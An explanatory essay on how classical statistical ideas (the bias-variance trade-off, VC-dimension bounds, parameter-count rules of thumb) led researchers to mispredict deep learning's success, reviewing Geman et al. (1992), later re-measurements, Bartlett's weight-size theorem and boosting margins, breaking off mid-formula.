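# How classical statistical intuitions led experienced practitioners to mispredict deep learning

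## Why did classical statistics warn against very large models?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large collections of examples, has produced most of the best-known results in machine learning since about 2012. Many experienced statisticians and machine learning researchers had expected it to fail. From about 1990, the usual teaching was that a model with very many adjustable numbers would fit the random noise in its data and predict badly, and that problems with many input variables would need more examples than anyone could collect. Both expectations were based on mathematics that is mostly still valid.

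A neural network is a function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of training examples. The average error on those examples is the training error. The test error is the average error on new examples from the same source, and it matters more to users because they already have the answers to the training examples. A model generalizes if it does well on new examples. It overfits if it follows accidents of the training data so closely that its predictions on new data get worse.

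The standard classroom example of overfitting uses polynomials. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions. If the points contain noise, the curve has to bend to reach every one of them, and it can swing far from the true curve in between. In *Generalization*, a set of course notes from Boston University, a cubic follows a small data set well. A polynomial of degree 9 brings the training error to zero, but students learn that it is not the better model.

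### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians made this worry precise by asking what would happen if someone trained the same kind of model many times, with a fresh training set each time. Suppose the quantity to predict at an input x is y = f(x) + z, where f(x) is the truth and z is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on one particular set gives a prediction h(x). Write a(x) for the average of h(x) over all possible training sets. Adding and subtracting a(x) splits the error into parts:

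y − h(x) = z + [f(x) − a(x)] + [a(x) − h(x)]

Now square both sides and average over the noise and over the training sets. The cross-products vanish, because z averages to zero independently of the training set, a(x) − h(x) averages to zero by the definition of a(x), and f(x) − a(x) is a constant. That leaves

average of (y − h)² = σ² + (f − a)² + average of (h − a)²

The first term is the noise, which no method can remove. The second is the square of the bias, where the bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction. The third is the variance, which measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another.

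Suppose the true value is 10 and the noise variance is 1. A method whose predictions average 8, with variance 1, has an expected squared error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the sum of squared bias, variance and noise. A method whose predictions average 9, with variance 0.5, has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The second method has both lower bias and lower variance. The decomposition is an identity that holds for every method, and it doesn't constrain how the terms change as a model gets bigger. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a master's thesis at the Université de Montréal, notes that a change in bias forces a change in variance only if the average error stays constant. In practice, the average error differs between models.

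The bias-variance trade-off is the further claim that enlarging a model lowers its bias and must raise its variance. Intuitively, a larger model can represent more functions, so it can come closer to the truth, but it also has more freedom to fit noise, so its predictions depend more on which examples happen to be in the training set. For some methods, one can prove that variance rises with size. When linear regression fits p parameters to N examples by least squares, the variance of its predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is σ²p/N, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the variance.

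The U-shaped curve follows once we add an assumption about bias. Suppose squared bias falls as 1/p, and take 100 examples with a noise variance of 1. With one parameter, squared bias and variance add up to 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. With ten parameters they add up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and with a hundred they are back at 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Up to ten parameters, each extra one removes more bias than it adds variance. Past ten, each adds more variance than it removes bias. As the model grows, test error therefore falls and then rises, while training error keeps falling. The statistician's job is then to find the model size with the lowest test error.

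The variance formula for the linear case requires the least-squares problem to have a single solution, a condition that is easy to overlook. There cannot be a single solution when the model has more parameters than examples, so the curve in the illustration stops at a hundred parameters.

Neal traces the bias-variance trade-off back at least to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander described it as an "uncertainty principle", and lists seven textbooks published between 1990 and 2016 that present it. One of them, a 2014 introduction by James and colleagues, states as a general rule that with more flexible methods "the variance will increase and the bias will decrease", so test error first declines and eventually rises. The trade-off is still taught in Gardos (2026), *Generalization*, the slides for the same Boston University course, which use the U-shaped test-error curve to illustrate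 it.

Teachers also applied the trade-off well beyond the setting in which it was derived. The derivation splits squared error into a sum of terms. As Neal points out, the error measures used for classification, where the answer is a category, don't split so neatly, but the trade-off became standard advice there too.

### VC dimension and the ceiling on error

Classification had its own theory, whose central results Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published from 1971 onwards. It led to a similar warning, because a bad function can fit the training examples by luck. If 1,024 people each guess the outcome of ten coin flips, on average one of them will get all ten right. With that many guessers, a perfect record is not evidence of skill. Training a model resembles picking the best guesser, because it selects, from all the functions the model can represent, one that does well on the training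 examples. The more functions there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one does well by chance.

For a finite number of functions, K, and m training examples, the argument yields the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user picks, every one of the functions satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( [ln K + ln(2/δ)] / 2m )

A network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^(32W) different settings. The logarithm of that number is proportional to W, so the penalty under the square root is proportional to W divided by the number of examples.

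If the weights can take any real value, K is infinite and the formula is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count of functions with a measure of capacity, meaning how wide a range of functions a model can represent. A model's VC dimension is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, for which the model can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels. A straight line in the plane can separate three points placed in a triangle under any labeling, but it cannot do this for any arrangement of four points. Its VC dimension is therefore three, which is also its number of parameters. The two numbers often match, but a classifier that labels points by the sign of sin(αx) has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

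With d for the VC dimension, and the number 2.718… written as e, the version of the guarantee that Neal gives is

test error ≤ training error + √( [8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ)] / m )

Theorems of this kind are generalization bounds, which limit how far test error can exceed training error. Take a VC dimension of 10,000, a training set of 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The ratio 2em/d is about 32.6, and its logarithm is about 3.48. Multiplying by 8 and by 10,000 gives roughly 279,000, to which the term with δ adds only 35. Dividing by 60,000 gives 4.65, and the square root of that gives a bound of about 2.2. Both errors are fractions of wrong answers, so the gap between them can never exceed 1. A bound of 2.2 therefore rules out nothing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

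More data brings the ceiling down slowly:

| Examples per unit of VC dimension | Examples when d = 10,000 | Ceiling on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 44 | 440,000 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.26 |
| 8,600 | 86 million | 0.10 |

Guaranteeing that test error lies within ten percentage points of training error would require about 8,600 examples per unit of VC dimension. Nobody in 1990 had that much data for a network of any size, and nobody treated the figure as a practical requirement.

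### From ceilings to a rule about parameters

Practitioners drew a weaker conclusion from the bounds. Neal quotes a 2012 textbook by Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, who concede that the VC bound is loose but argue that it tends to be about equally loose for different models, so it can still rank them. They add that in real applications, models with a lower VC dimension tend to generalize better. By this reasoning, a user can ignore the bound's absolute value and still prefer the model with the lower bound. The argument relies on claims about experience that are not part of the theorem.

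The key result for neural networks came from *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989), which showed that the VC dimension of a network of threshold units stays close to its number of weights. A threshold unit outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cut-off. A network with W weights (counting each unit's threshold as a weight) and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN). If the network has a single layer of units between input and output, its VC dimension is also at least about W. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 100 units in that middle layer has about 10,200 weights and a VC dimension between 10,000 and 165,000. The worked example above is therefore a reasonable, if generous, approximation for a network of roughly that size.

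Baum and Haussler then used capacity to bound the number of training examples a network needs. Suppose the goal is to get at most a fraction ε of future examples wrong. A network trained on at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples will almost certainly meet this goal if it gets at most a fraction ε/2 of them wrong. For the network with 10,200 weights and a target of 90% accuracy, that is about 34 million examples. They also proved that with fewer than about 3,100 examples, for the same network and target, every learning procedure has some chance of missing the goal on at least one possible source of data, even though a perfect setting of the weights exists.

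Baum and Haussler arrived at a figure between 3,100 and 34 million by dropping the constants and the logarithms, which leaves W/ε, or ten training examples per weight for 90% accuracy. They noted that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb in 1987 and that it appeared to work fairly well in practice. They acknowledged that their constants were crude and expected the true values to be closer to 1. For the network above, the rule gives about 100,000 examples, some 330 times fewer than the theorem that seemed to support it. The idea that examples should grow in proportion to weights came from the proof, but the figure of ten per weight came from experience with the small networks of the 1980s.

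The rule also limits how large a model can be for a given number of examples. Someone with 60,000 examples who wants 90% accuracy should use no more than 6,000 weights, and someone who wants 99% should use no more than 600. Baum and Haussler noted that if training sets most of the weights to zero, the relevant count is closer to the number of nonzero weights, so a designer could start with a large network and prune it. In both cases, they advised keeping the number of nonzero weights well below the number of examples.

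In *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, Bottou compared the standard VC bound with the test error of a real network. He split 1,000 images of handwritten digits at random into two halves, trained a network with 60,000 parameters on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this for 1,000 different splits. The median test error was about 0.14, while the standard VC argument gave an upper bound of 1.25. The rule of thumb does no better. It calls for roughly 430,000 training examples for a network with 60,000 parameters to reach an error of 0.14, but this network had 500.

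Bottou lists several reasons why the bound is loose. One is that the theorem has to hold for the worst possible source of data, and handwritten digits are far from the worst. Another is that it has to cover every function the network could represent, including functions that no sensible training procedure would reach.

Statisticians had a separate warning about problems with many input variables, called the curse of dimensionality. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 100 examples cover one variable densely, covering ten variables at the same density takes 100^10 examples, or a hundred billion billion.

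### Where the advice worked

None of this was superstition. Researchers had measured the trade-off in method after method, and in several of them it is close to unavoidable.

Nearest-neighbour prediction is the clearest case. To predict the value at a new point, the method averages the values of the k closest training examples. If the positions of the training examples are fixed, the prediction's variance is exactly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With k = 1, the prediction copies a single noisy value. Raising k to 50 mostly cancels the noise, but some of the neighbours are now far away, where the true value may be different, so the bias grows. The model is most complex when k is smallest, and the best k usually lies between the extremes. Kernel regression instead uses a weighted average in which nearby examples count for more, and the width of the weighting plays the same role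 as k. Neal reports that experiments with both methods on handwritten digits gave clear U-shaped curves.

Neal also cites a 1975 study by Wahba and Wold, which found the trade-off when varying the amount of smoothing in cubic splines, smooth curves pieced together from cubic polynomials. A 2002 study by Geurts, which he cites too, found it when varying the size of decision trees, which predict by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the input. The trade-off also appears in polynomials as their degree rises.

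In everyday work with small samples, the textbook advice to keep models small was usually right. In a medical study with 40 patients, for example, the fitted values of a linear regression on 3 variables have an average variance of 3/40 of the noise variance (leaving out the constant term). With 30 variables, the variance is ten times as large, and the larger model will predict worse unless the 27 additional variables add a good deal of real information.

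For neural networks, theorists had no exact formula for variance, only upper bounds. Neal cites one that Andrew Barron proved in 1994 for networks with a single hidden layer. It bounds a quantity closely related to variance, and it rises in proportion to the number of units. An upper bound can rise without the error itself rising, but it was natural to read the rising bound as a rising error because error did rise with model size in many other methods.

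## What did the best-known statistical critique of neural networks predict in 1992?

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) used the statistical warning to judge neural networks as a whole. Stuart Geman was an applied mathematician at Brown University, and Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat worked at ESPCI, an engineering school in Paris. Their paper introduced many machine learning researchers to the split of error into bias and variance. In a blog post, Neal counted more than 3,700 citations of it, over 180 of them in 2019. The paper is a good test case because it published the authors' reasoning, predictions and data together, including a result that went against their predictions.

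### The argument

Geman and colleagues classed neural networks trained by backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error) as nonparametric methods, like nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Parametric methods assume the form of the answer in advance, for example that a straight line separates two classes, and use the data only to estimate a few numbers, whereas nonparametric methods do not assume a form. They based this classification on consistency, the defining property of nonparametric methods, which means that predictions approach the best possible ones for practically any problem as the training set grows without limit. No single network is consistent, because there are always functions it cannot represent. But theorists had proved that networks become consistent if their size increases at a suitable rate with the number of examples,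 provided that training finds the best weights.

They argued that when data are limited, consistent methods face a bias-variance trade-off, in which "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Bias and variance can both shrink to zero only if the designer adds flexibility slowly as the number of examples grows. A general-purpose method therefore needs an enormous training set for a complicated task. They thought faster hardware would not help, because the shortage was of examples. Calculations based on VC dimension also gave prohibitively large sample sizes. They conceded that these were worst-case figures that could be improved, but thought that anyone who assumes almost nothing about the answer would still need a great many examples.

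The problem was worse for perception, because images have so many input variables. Geman and colleagues used images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels in their own experiments. There are 2^256 such images, or about 10^77, so no training set will cover them. A system that learns from raw pixels must therefore extrapolate, that is, respond correctly to inputs unlike any it was trained on. General-purpose methods extrapolate by assuming that the answer changes smoothly or has a simple form, and Geman and colleagues expected these assumptions to be too weak for most interesting problems.

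They illustrated the point with a sine wave that separates two classes of points in a rectangle. If the wave repeats more and more times within the rectangle while the number of training points stays fixed, there are eventually too few points per period to trace the boundary, and every general-purpose method fails. Someone who expects a repeating pattern can fit periodic functions and has a much better chance with the same points.

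For perception, too, their remedy was to build in the important generalizations before training begins. An engineer might supply a representation that stays the same when an object moves or turns, leaving the machine little to learn except each object's name. They called this designing bias, because it deliberately narrows the range of functions the machine can learn. It does no harm as long as that range includes the true function or a good approximation of it. (Later researchers use the term inductive bias for anything that makes a learning method prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well.) They admitted that in many cases "designing the right biases amounts to solving the problem".

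They were fairly optimistic about problems outside perception. General Motors had used decision trees to study 80 variables in casting engine parts, with only 470 examples, and had cut its scrap rate by over 75%. The company only had to find some settings that worked, so it could ignore settings for which it had no data. Lenders had a comfortable ratio of data to variables, with thousands of loan records described by 20 or so variables.

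Many researchers hoped that networks would do better than older methods because their hidden units, the units between input and output, could develop useful internal representations of the data. Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect this. They saw hidden units as one more way to achieve consistency, unlikely to do much better than, say, Gaussian kernels. Much of their argument depended on this view, because without it the poor record of older methods on raw images would have been little evidence about networks.

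### The predictions

The abstract describes "current-generation" feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, as "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", regardless of hardware. The claim covers only the networks of the time, so later designs could in principle do better.

The prediction about handwriting has no such limit. Geman and colleagues imagined a machine that reads every unambiguous handwritten character, whatever the writing tool, surface, size, position, orientation or lighting. A human reader would label each of these characters without hesitation, so the lowest possible error is zero. In theory, a network's error would approach zero as the network and its training set grew. But they wrote that the training set would in practice always be considerably smaller than any nonparametric method needs to come meaningfully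 close, and that for complex perceptual tasks like this one, a "sufficiently large training set" exists "only in theory".

They closed with a similar claim about recognizing objects in real scenes. They wrote that learning to do this from examples was "not feasible: too many examples would be needed". They thought that important properties had to be built in and perhaps tuned later by experience, and that the machine's ability to sort things into categories must also be largely built in.

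None of these predictions included a date or a number of examples, so nobody can check "too many" exactly, but "always" and "only in theory" are strong enough claims to check.

### The experiments with sine waves and digits

The first experiments used the sine-wave problem, with three periods of the wave and 100 training points, half from each class. In one version the wave determined the class exactly. In the other, each point was shifted at random by up to one unit before the wave determined its class, which blurred the boundary. Geman and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 15 hidden units on 100 independently drawn training sets and measured bias and variance directly. The network with 15 hidden units did best with the exact boundary, but the network with one hidden unit did best with the blurred boundary, as the trade-off would suggest. Even the largest network, with two inputs,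 15 hidden units and one output, had only 61 weights.

Geman and colleagues next turned to handwritten digits. Isabelle Guyon of AT&T Bell Laboratories had collected 1,200 of them from 12 people who copied a standard model. The task was too easy to show the effects they wanted to study, so they flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. They set aside 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest. Nearest neighbours and kernel regression followed the textbook pattern.

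The networks were harder to study because the results depended on how long they were trained. With four hidden units, total error was lowest after about 100 training steps. After that, the fit to the training digits kept improving while predictions on the test digits got worse. The comparison of different widths, up to 24 hidden units, therefore stopped each network at the step with the lowest total error. The best mean squared error was about 2, which by the paper's own rough conversion means that the network misread some 40% of the test digits.

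They summed up the comparison by writing that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", but noted that variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to problems with convergence, meaning that training had not settled on its final weights, and perhaps to their own decision to stop training early.

A last experiment tested the value of built-in structure, this time on clean digits. Nearest-neighbour prediction needs a measure of distance between pictures. The simplest measure counts the pixels that differ, but it makes a digit look very different from a copy of itself moved one pixel to the side. Bienenstock and Doursat had developed a measure of how much one picture must be bent to match the other. Moving the whole digit adds nothing to this distance, and small distortions add little. Nearest-neighbour prediction with pixel counting did about as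 well as the best network, and with the bending measure it did significantly better than both.

### Neal's re-reading and new measurements

Neal re-examined the published curves and concluded that they had never supported the claim about hidden units. In the digit experiment, variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the plot. In the sine-wave experiment with the exact boundary, it falls between about 7 and 15 hidden units. In the blog post, Neal praised the authors for publishing a result that went against their claim, and blamed their explanation of it on anchoring, the habit of interpreting new evidence in light of an initial belief.

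The dip in variance looks less like an accident because it began at roughly the network size where weights outnumber the values to be fitted, which is where the classical variance formula for linear regression stops applying. The digit plot runs to 24 hidden units, and variance falls over the last two thirds, starting at about eight. A network with 256 inputs, eight hidden units and ten outputs has 2,146 weights, while a training set of 200 digits with ten target outputs each has 2,000 values to fit. The match is only approximate, since the networks stopped training early and the plot is coarse.

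Neal's criticism does not refute the result on the blurred sine wave, where the smallest network performed best and variance was higher with 15 hidden units than with one. The 1992 paper does show a trade-off in network width, but in networks with at most 61 weights, trained on noisy data.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) tested the claim on larger networks in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They measured bias and variance for networks with one hidden layer, using the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They also used a subset of MNIST with 100 training examples and a noisy sine curve with 80 training examples. For each network width, they resampled the training set 50 times and trained a network on each sample. They left out the usual methods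 of preventing overfitting and generally kept training long after the networks had fitted every training example.

Bias and variance both fell on every data set as the networks got wider. For the sine curve, the networks had from 5 to 10,000 hidden units, and the widest had about 30,000 parameters for 80 examples. A hundred networks of that width produced curves that resembled one another more closely than those of narrower networks, although the usual reasoning predicted that they would differ wildly.

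These results also count against the 1992 explanation that unfinished training caused the dip. If it had, variance should have risen once the networks were trained to the end, and it didn't. Stopping early made no difference to the trend on the full data sets. On the 100 digits, variance also fell under two other training procedures, including the one Geman and colleagues had used, plain gradient descent on the whole training set.

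The small-data result concerns well-tuned networks. The researchers tuned the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights, separately for each width. When Neal used the same step size for all widths, the curve was U-shaped and bias no longer fell steadily. Neal reasonably argues that tuning makes the comparison fairer, because a fixed step size suits some widths better than others.

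Neal and colleagues also split the variance into a part due to the training data and a part due to the random starting weights. Suppose two networks trained on set A predict 0.6 and 0.8 for the same input, and two trained on set B predict 0.7 and 0.9. Within each set, the variance from the starting weights is 0.01. The averages for the two sets are 0.7 and 0.8, so the variance from the data is 0.0025. The two parts add up to 0.0125, the variance of all four predictions. To estimate both parts for real networks, the researchers trained 100 networks at each width, using ten training sets and ten random starts per set.

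Once the networks had more parameters than they needed, the variance from the starting weights shrank as width increased, while the variance from the data rose slowly and then levelled off. The classical intuition was partly right, since larger networks did respond somewhat more to the choice of training set, but the fall in variance from the starting weights outweighed that increase.

Even in linear regression, variance can stop growing as parameters are added. The variance on the training inputs is σ²p/N only until the number of parameters, p, exceeds the number of examples, N. After that, the formula uses the number of independent directions in the training inputs in place of p, and that number cannot exceed N. With 100 examples, the variance is 0.5σ² at 50 parameters, σ² at 100 and still σ² at 1,000, because gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged in directions where the data contain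 no information. This result doesn't establish what happens on new inputs.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, differ from Neal in reading the 1992 data as evidence that variance rises with width. They trained a 34-layer image network on halves of CIFAR10, 25,000 pictures each, at widths from one eighth of the standard size to four times it. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Variance was small enough compared with bias that total error fell throughout. They found the same rise and fall in variance in networks with one hidden layer trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. This helps to reconcile the two readings, because the trade-off would appear in experiments that stopped at small widths but not in those that started at large ones.

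The training procedure seems to matter as much as the network. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) reports that networks kept improving with width under stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples. When the experimenters instead drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data, extra width soon stopped helping. The consistency theory that Geman and colleagues relied on does not allow for this difference, because it assumes that training finds the best-fitting function. They acknowledged that the theory does not describe what backpropagation does.

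These results all concern width. When Neal added layers to plain networks instead, variance rose roughly in proportion to depth, and test error soon got much worse. With carefully chosen starting weights, variance rose only slightly, and going from 25 to 200 layers added only about 0.1% to the test error. Yang and colleagues also found that deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance.

### Which predictions held up?

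As a description of 1992, the abstract's verdict was fair. No network of that time could recognize everyday objects in ordinary photographs.

Neural networks also did need a lot of data. The digit experiments used training sets of 200 images. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, and by 1998 the best networks misread fewer than 1% of its test digits. ImageNet, the dataset used in the best-known object recognition contest, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2015 the best networks included the right category among their five guesses for more than 96% of its test images. Software now transcribes most ordinary handwriting from photographs, with some mistakes.

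The prediction was wrong that such quantities of data were out of reach. Nobody has built a reader that never errs, so the strictest version of the handwriting task remains unsolved, but training sets large enough for practical accuracy turned out to exist. These sets still came nowhere near covering the possible inputs, since a million photographs is a tiny number compared with the 10^77 possible black-and-white grids of only 256 pixels. Dense coverage proved unnecessary, partly because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests.

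Hardware mattered more than the abstract suggested. The later successes depended on training with a million photographs instead of 200 digits, and faster computers made that possible, although they do not reduce the number of examples a method needs.

The best part of the paper was its advice to build in structure. Geman and colleagues cited work from the late 1980s in which constrained networks beat general-purpose ones, including a network by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten zip codes. That network used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a stroke detector learned in one corner works everywhere else. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. Since 2020, vision transformers, which have much less visual structure built in, have matched them, usually after training on far more images. This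 fits the 1992 argument well, because it treated structure and examples as partial substitutes.

But much less built-in structure was needed than they expected. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere, but nothing about digits, faces or dogs. The networks learned to recognize those from labelled examples, along with most of the intermediate features that distinguish them. So the claims that categorization must be largely built in and that important properties could not be learned were both wrong.

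The expectation that networks would perform much like other nonparametric methods also failed. From 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, deep networks led the field in object recognition, and nearest neighbours or Gaussian kernels applied to raw pixels never came close. The near-tie between nearest neighbours and networks in 1992 came from 200 training digits, so it was weak evidence about a million photographs. The theoretical case for expecting networks and kernels to do equally well when examples are scarce was no stronger. It rested mainly on consistency, a property that all these methods share when examples are unlimited, and Geman and colleagues themselves warned that consistency is little guide to practical problems.

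## What evidence against the warning existed by 2000?

The falling variance in the 1992 digit experiment was one of several published results that did not fit the warning. Between 1989 and 2000, researchers trained networks far too large by the standards of the time and found that these networks often predicted well. Some researchers also proposed explanations, one with a theorem about neural networks.

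### Early tests on characters and simple functions

In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, a 1989 conference paper, Martin and Pittman trained networks to read capital letters written with a stylus and digits from bank checks. They had 40,000 digits, each scaled to a grid of 15 by 24 grey pixels, and kept 4,000 for testing. Their digit networks had 50, 170 or 383 units in a single hidden layer, giving them between 18,560 and 142,103 weights. Using fewer hidden units did not improve generalization with training sets ranging from 100 to 35,200 digits, although it should have if capacity controlled generalization. The best network misread 4% of the test digits. A person who sorted the same images misread 3.4%, because the software had cut some digits out of the checks badly.

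Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight implied that the largest network needed about 1.4 million examples to reach 90% accuracy. Martin and Pittman found that about 5,000 were enough, or one example for every 28 weights. They also tried convolution, which cut the number of weights from 62,210 to 4,857, but predictions improved only slightly, and mainly when training sets were small. In the journal version (1991), they reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization".

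Martin and Pittman offered two of the explanations that Bottou gives for why VC bounds are loose: reading characters is presumably easier than the worst case, and training probably reaches only a tiny share of the functions that a network can represent. Later work took up the second idea, but Martin and Pittman inferred it from their results and did not test it. They admitted that they usually stopped training at an error of 2–3% on the training set, which may have prevented overfitting, although they saw none when they trained for longer on large training sets.

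Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), tested the theory on functions whose right answers they knew. For a network that fits every training example, the VC bound on test error is roughly the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, so doubling the examples halves the bound. One task was to determine whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 500 and tested them on 2,048 new examples. The error fell exponentially, much faster than the bound. For example, if an exponential curve falls from 10% error at 100 examples to 1% at 200, it reaches 0.1% at 300.

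They then let each input be any number between 0 and 1 and asked whether the total exceeded 25. The error of the same kind of network now fell only at the 1/m rate and stayed within a constant factor of the theoretical bounds. A harder pair of tasks, which required hidden units, gave a similar but less clear-cut result. VC dimension could not explain the difference, because it was the same for both kinds of input. Cohn and Tesauro concluded that some problems are much easier to learn than the theory suggests, but also that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to ordinary performance than people had realized.

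One theory held that errors would fall exponentially if there were a gap just above zero error, where no network's error rate fell. The journal version, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), reported no evidence of such a gap. The networks tested had fewer than 100 weights, so the experiments provide little evidence about oversized networks.

### Networks with more weights than examples

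By 1995, Leo Breiman, a prominent statistician who had helped develop decision trees, was treating the success of large networks as a fact that needed explaining. In a commentary written after refereeing papers for NIPS, the main neural network conference, he listed important and largely unanswered questions, including "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) repeats the question and describes it as still relevant 28 years later.

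In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi gave random weights to a network with 20 inputs, ten hidden units and one output, then trained other networks to reproduce its outputs. They therefore knew that ten hidden units were enough for zero error. The other networks had 10 to 50 hidden units, or 221 to 1,101 weights, and were all trained for the same number of updates, without early stopping or any other protection against overfitting. With 2,000 training examples, the average test error was lowest at 40 hidden units. With 200 examples, fewer than the weights in any of these networks, it was lowest at 30, although all the networks predicted poorly.

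They also trained networks to recognize ten people from photographs, with five training pictures and five test pictures of each person. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 for every training picture. The largest network had the lowest test error, and doubling the training time barely changed the results. Each picture had ten target outputs, one per person, so a fairer ratio is 36 weights per target value, which is still far more than the usual rules allowed.

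Lawrence and colleagues thought that larger networks were easier to train. None of the networks in the artificial task reached zero training error, but the larger ones generally came closer, perhaps because the extra weights helped gradient descent avoid getting stuck. The researchers expected the larger networks' advantage to disappear if the small ones were trained perfectly. This explains how a larger network can do better, but not why the extra weights did so little harm. On that, they could report only that the learned functions stayed fairly smooth and that the extra weights contributed little to the output.

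Other evidence supported the warning. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Müller and others that found strong overfitting in networks with up to 256 weights when there were few training examples.

### Bartlett's theorem on the size of the weights

Also in 1996, Peter Bartlett of the Australian National University gave a theoretical reason why extra weights might be harmless. In *For valid generalization*, he proved a generalization bound that depends on the magnitude of the weights rather than their number.

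The theorem uses information that the VC bound ignores. A network that sorts inputs into two classes usually outputs a number, and the sign of the number gives the class. An output of 0.9 is a clear answer, while 0.01 is nearly a toss-up. Pick a threshold γ between 0 and 1, and count a training example as a failure if the network gets its class wrong or gives an output closer to zero than γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

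test error ≤ share of training examples that fail + √( (2/m) [ d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ) ] )

Here m is again the number of training examples, but d is now the fat-shattering dimension. This is roughly the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way with some room to spare, where γ determines how much room. For a network with one hidden layer, leaving out constants and some logarithms, Bartlett showed that d is at most about

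B² A⁶ log n / γ⁴

where n is the number of inputs, B limits the size of each input, and A limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights going into any one unit. The number of hidden units appears nowhere. A unit with ten incoming weights of 0.5 and a unit with a thousand incoming weights of 0.005 both have a sum of 5, so the theorem treats them alike. Doubling A, on the other hand, multiplies the limit on d by 64 and calls for roughly 64 times as many examples.

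The number of units drops out because a large network with small weights is always close to some small network. Suppose the output adds up the signals of a million hidden units, with a total weight of at most A. If we draw a few hundred of those units at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their weights, and average their signals with the right signs and scale, the result will be close to the original output. The error depends on A and the number of units drawn, much as the precision of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

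The bound is still very loose. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a fat-shattering dimension of only 100, the square-root term is 0.99, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. But it does show that counting weights can be the wrong way to measure capacity.

Bartlett called his result a "plausible explanation" for the performance of real networks, but it applies only if those networks have small weights and fit the training data well. He did not measure any networks to check this. Lawrence and colleagues found that when they generated data from a network with large weights, the networks trained on those data had smaller weights on average. Bartlett also pointed out that his theorem supports two common practices, stopping training early and penalizing large weights, because both keep weights small.

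### Boosting and margins

The same puzzle appeared in boosting, a method unrelated to neural networks. Boosting combines many simple classifiers, often decision trees, by vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, trains each new tree with more weight on the training examples that earlier trees tended to misclassify, and it gives more accurate trees larger votes. In the two-class version, a tree with a weighted error rate of ε gets a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), about 1.1 for an error rate of 10% and 0.2 for 40%.

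Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, applied AdaBoost to a standard data set of printed letters. A single tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. The combined vote of five trees made no errors on the training set and misclassified 8.4% of the test set. Test error kept falling as more trees were added, reaching 3.1% after 1,000 trees, when the classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. By the textbook rule, training should have stopped at five trees, since more could only add complexity. Freund and Schapire had earlier used Baum and Haussler's methods to analyse boosting, and that analysis predicted that test error would eventually rise.

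Their new explanation resembles Bartlett's. They define an example's margin as the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong answer. If 60% of the vote goes to the right letter, 30% to another and 10% to a third, the margin is 0.3. A vote can be right on every training example and still be close on many of them. Training error stayed at zero from five trees to 100, but the vote became much more decisive, as the share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% to zero.

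For two classes and a finite number K of possible trees, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + C √( [ln m · ln K / θ² + ln(1/δ)] / m )

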